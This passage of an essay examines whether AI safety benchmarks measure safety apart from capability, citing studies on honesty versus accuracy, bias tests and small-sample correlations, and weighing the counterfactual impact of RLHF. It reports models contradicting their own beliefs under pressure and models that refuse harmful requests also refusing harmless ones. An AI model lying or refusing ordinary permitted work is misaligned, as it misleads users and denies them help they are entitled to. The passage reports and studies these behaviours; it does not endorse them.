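Later research supports the warning but complicates it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87% with accuracy and -60% with honesty. A test that combines honesty and accuracy in one score could therefore show improvement while models lied more.

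Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Results on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability than to one another, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. They also found that BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test in recent commercial releases, behaves more like a reasoning test. In one of its questions, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or just bad reasoning.

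Refusing harmful requests was an exception because it did not simply follow capability. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Describing eight benchmarks took three separate factors: strictness about refusing, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context. If a developer reports one overall safety score, a gain on one factor could hide a loss on another.

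Small samples are a further problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of -0.64 between two tests of AI agents across seven models, which looked like a clear trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The "Safetywashing" study had a larger sample of 26 chat models, but many came from the same few families, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

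Models don't reliably become safer as they become more capable. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more optimistic and describes alignment as improving with capability on several measures, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a stronger model may deserve a worse safety score even if its intentions are no worse, because it can help design a weapon that a weak model couldn't.

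Safety research can pass the stricter test. AI agents at Anthropic invented training methods to reduce deception and other faults, and these methods raised safety scores while preserving the model's capability. That is much better evidence of a separate contribution to safety than a new model that improves on everything. It doesn't show how the methods will affect the AI market, which was the main worry about RLHF.

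### Writing the counterfactual down in advance

An evaluator who went by the goals of 2017 would call RLHF a great success, even if another laboratory would have achieved the same thing six months later and the research therefore gained only six months of progress. A goal-free evaluator would be more likely to notice the millions of users and the race between Google and Microsoft, but might also credit RLHF with later developments that would have happened without it.

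At the pool, the evaluator could test children in a town without free lessons for comparison. Researchers can measure in experiments what RLHF does to a model, but its effects on investment and on other researchers happened only once, so there is no comparison case. Evaluators can safely conclude that RLHF made assistants more useful and contributed to ChatGPT's success, but not that the research was good because the researchers cared about safety, or bad because companies made money from it. Whether it left people safer overall is still unknown, and anyone who gives a firm verdict should state how soon they think others would have developed the method.

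Better records of what the team expected would have helped evaluators. Habryka remembers Christiano doubting, before ChatGPT, that RLHF would have such a large commercial effect, but says he may be misremembering. Christiano insists he never thought RLHF depended on him. If the team had written down in 2017 when it expected competitors to develop the method, how that would affect sales, and which safety research would become possible in the meantime, an evaluator could now compare those forecasts with what happened. Researchers starting a safety project today could write down similar forecasts in an afternoon.
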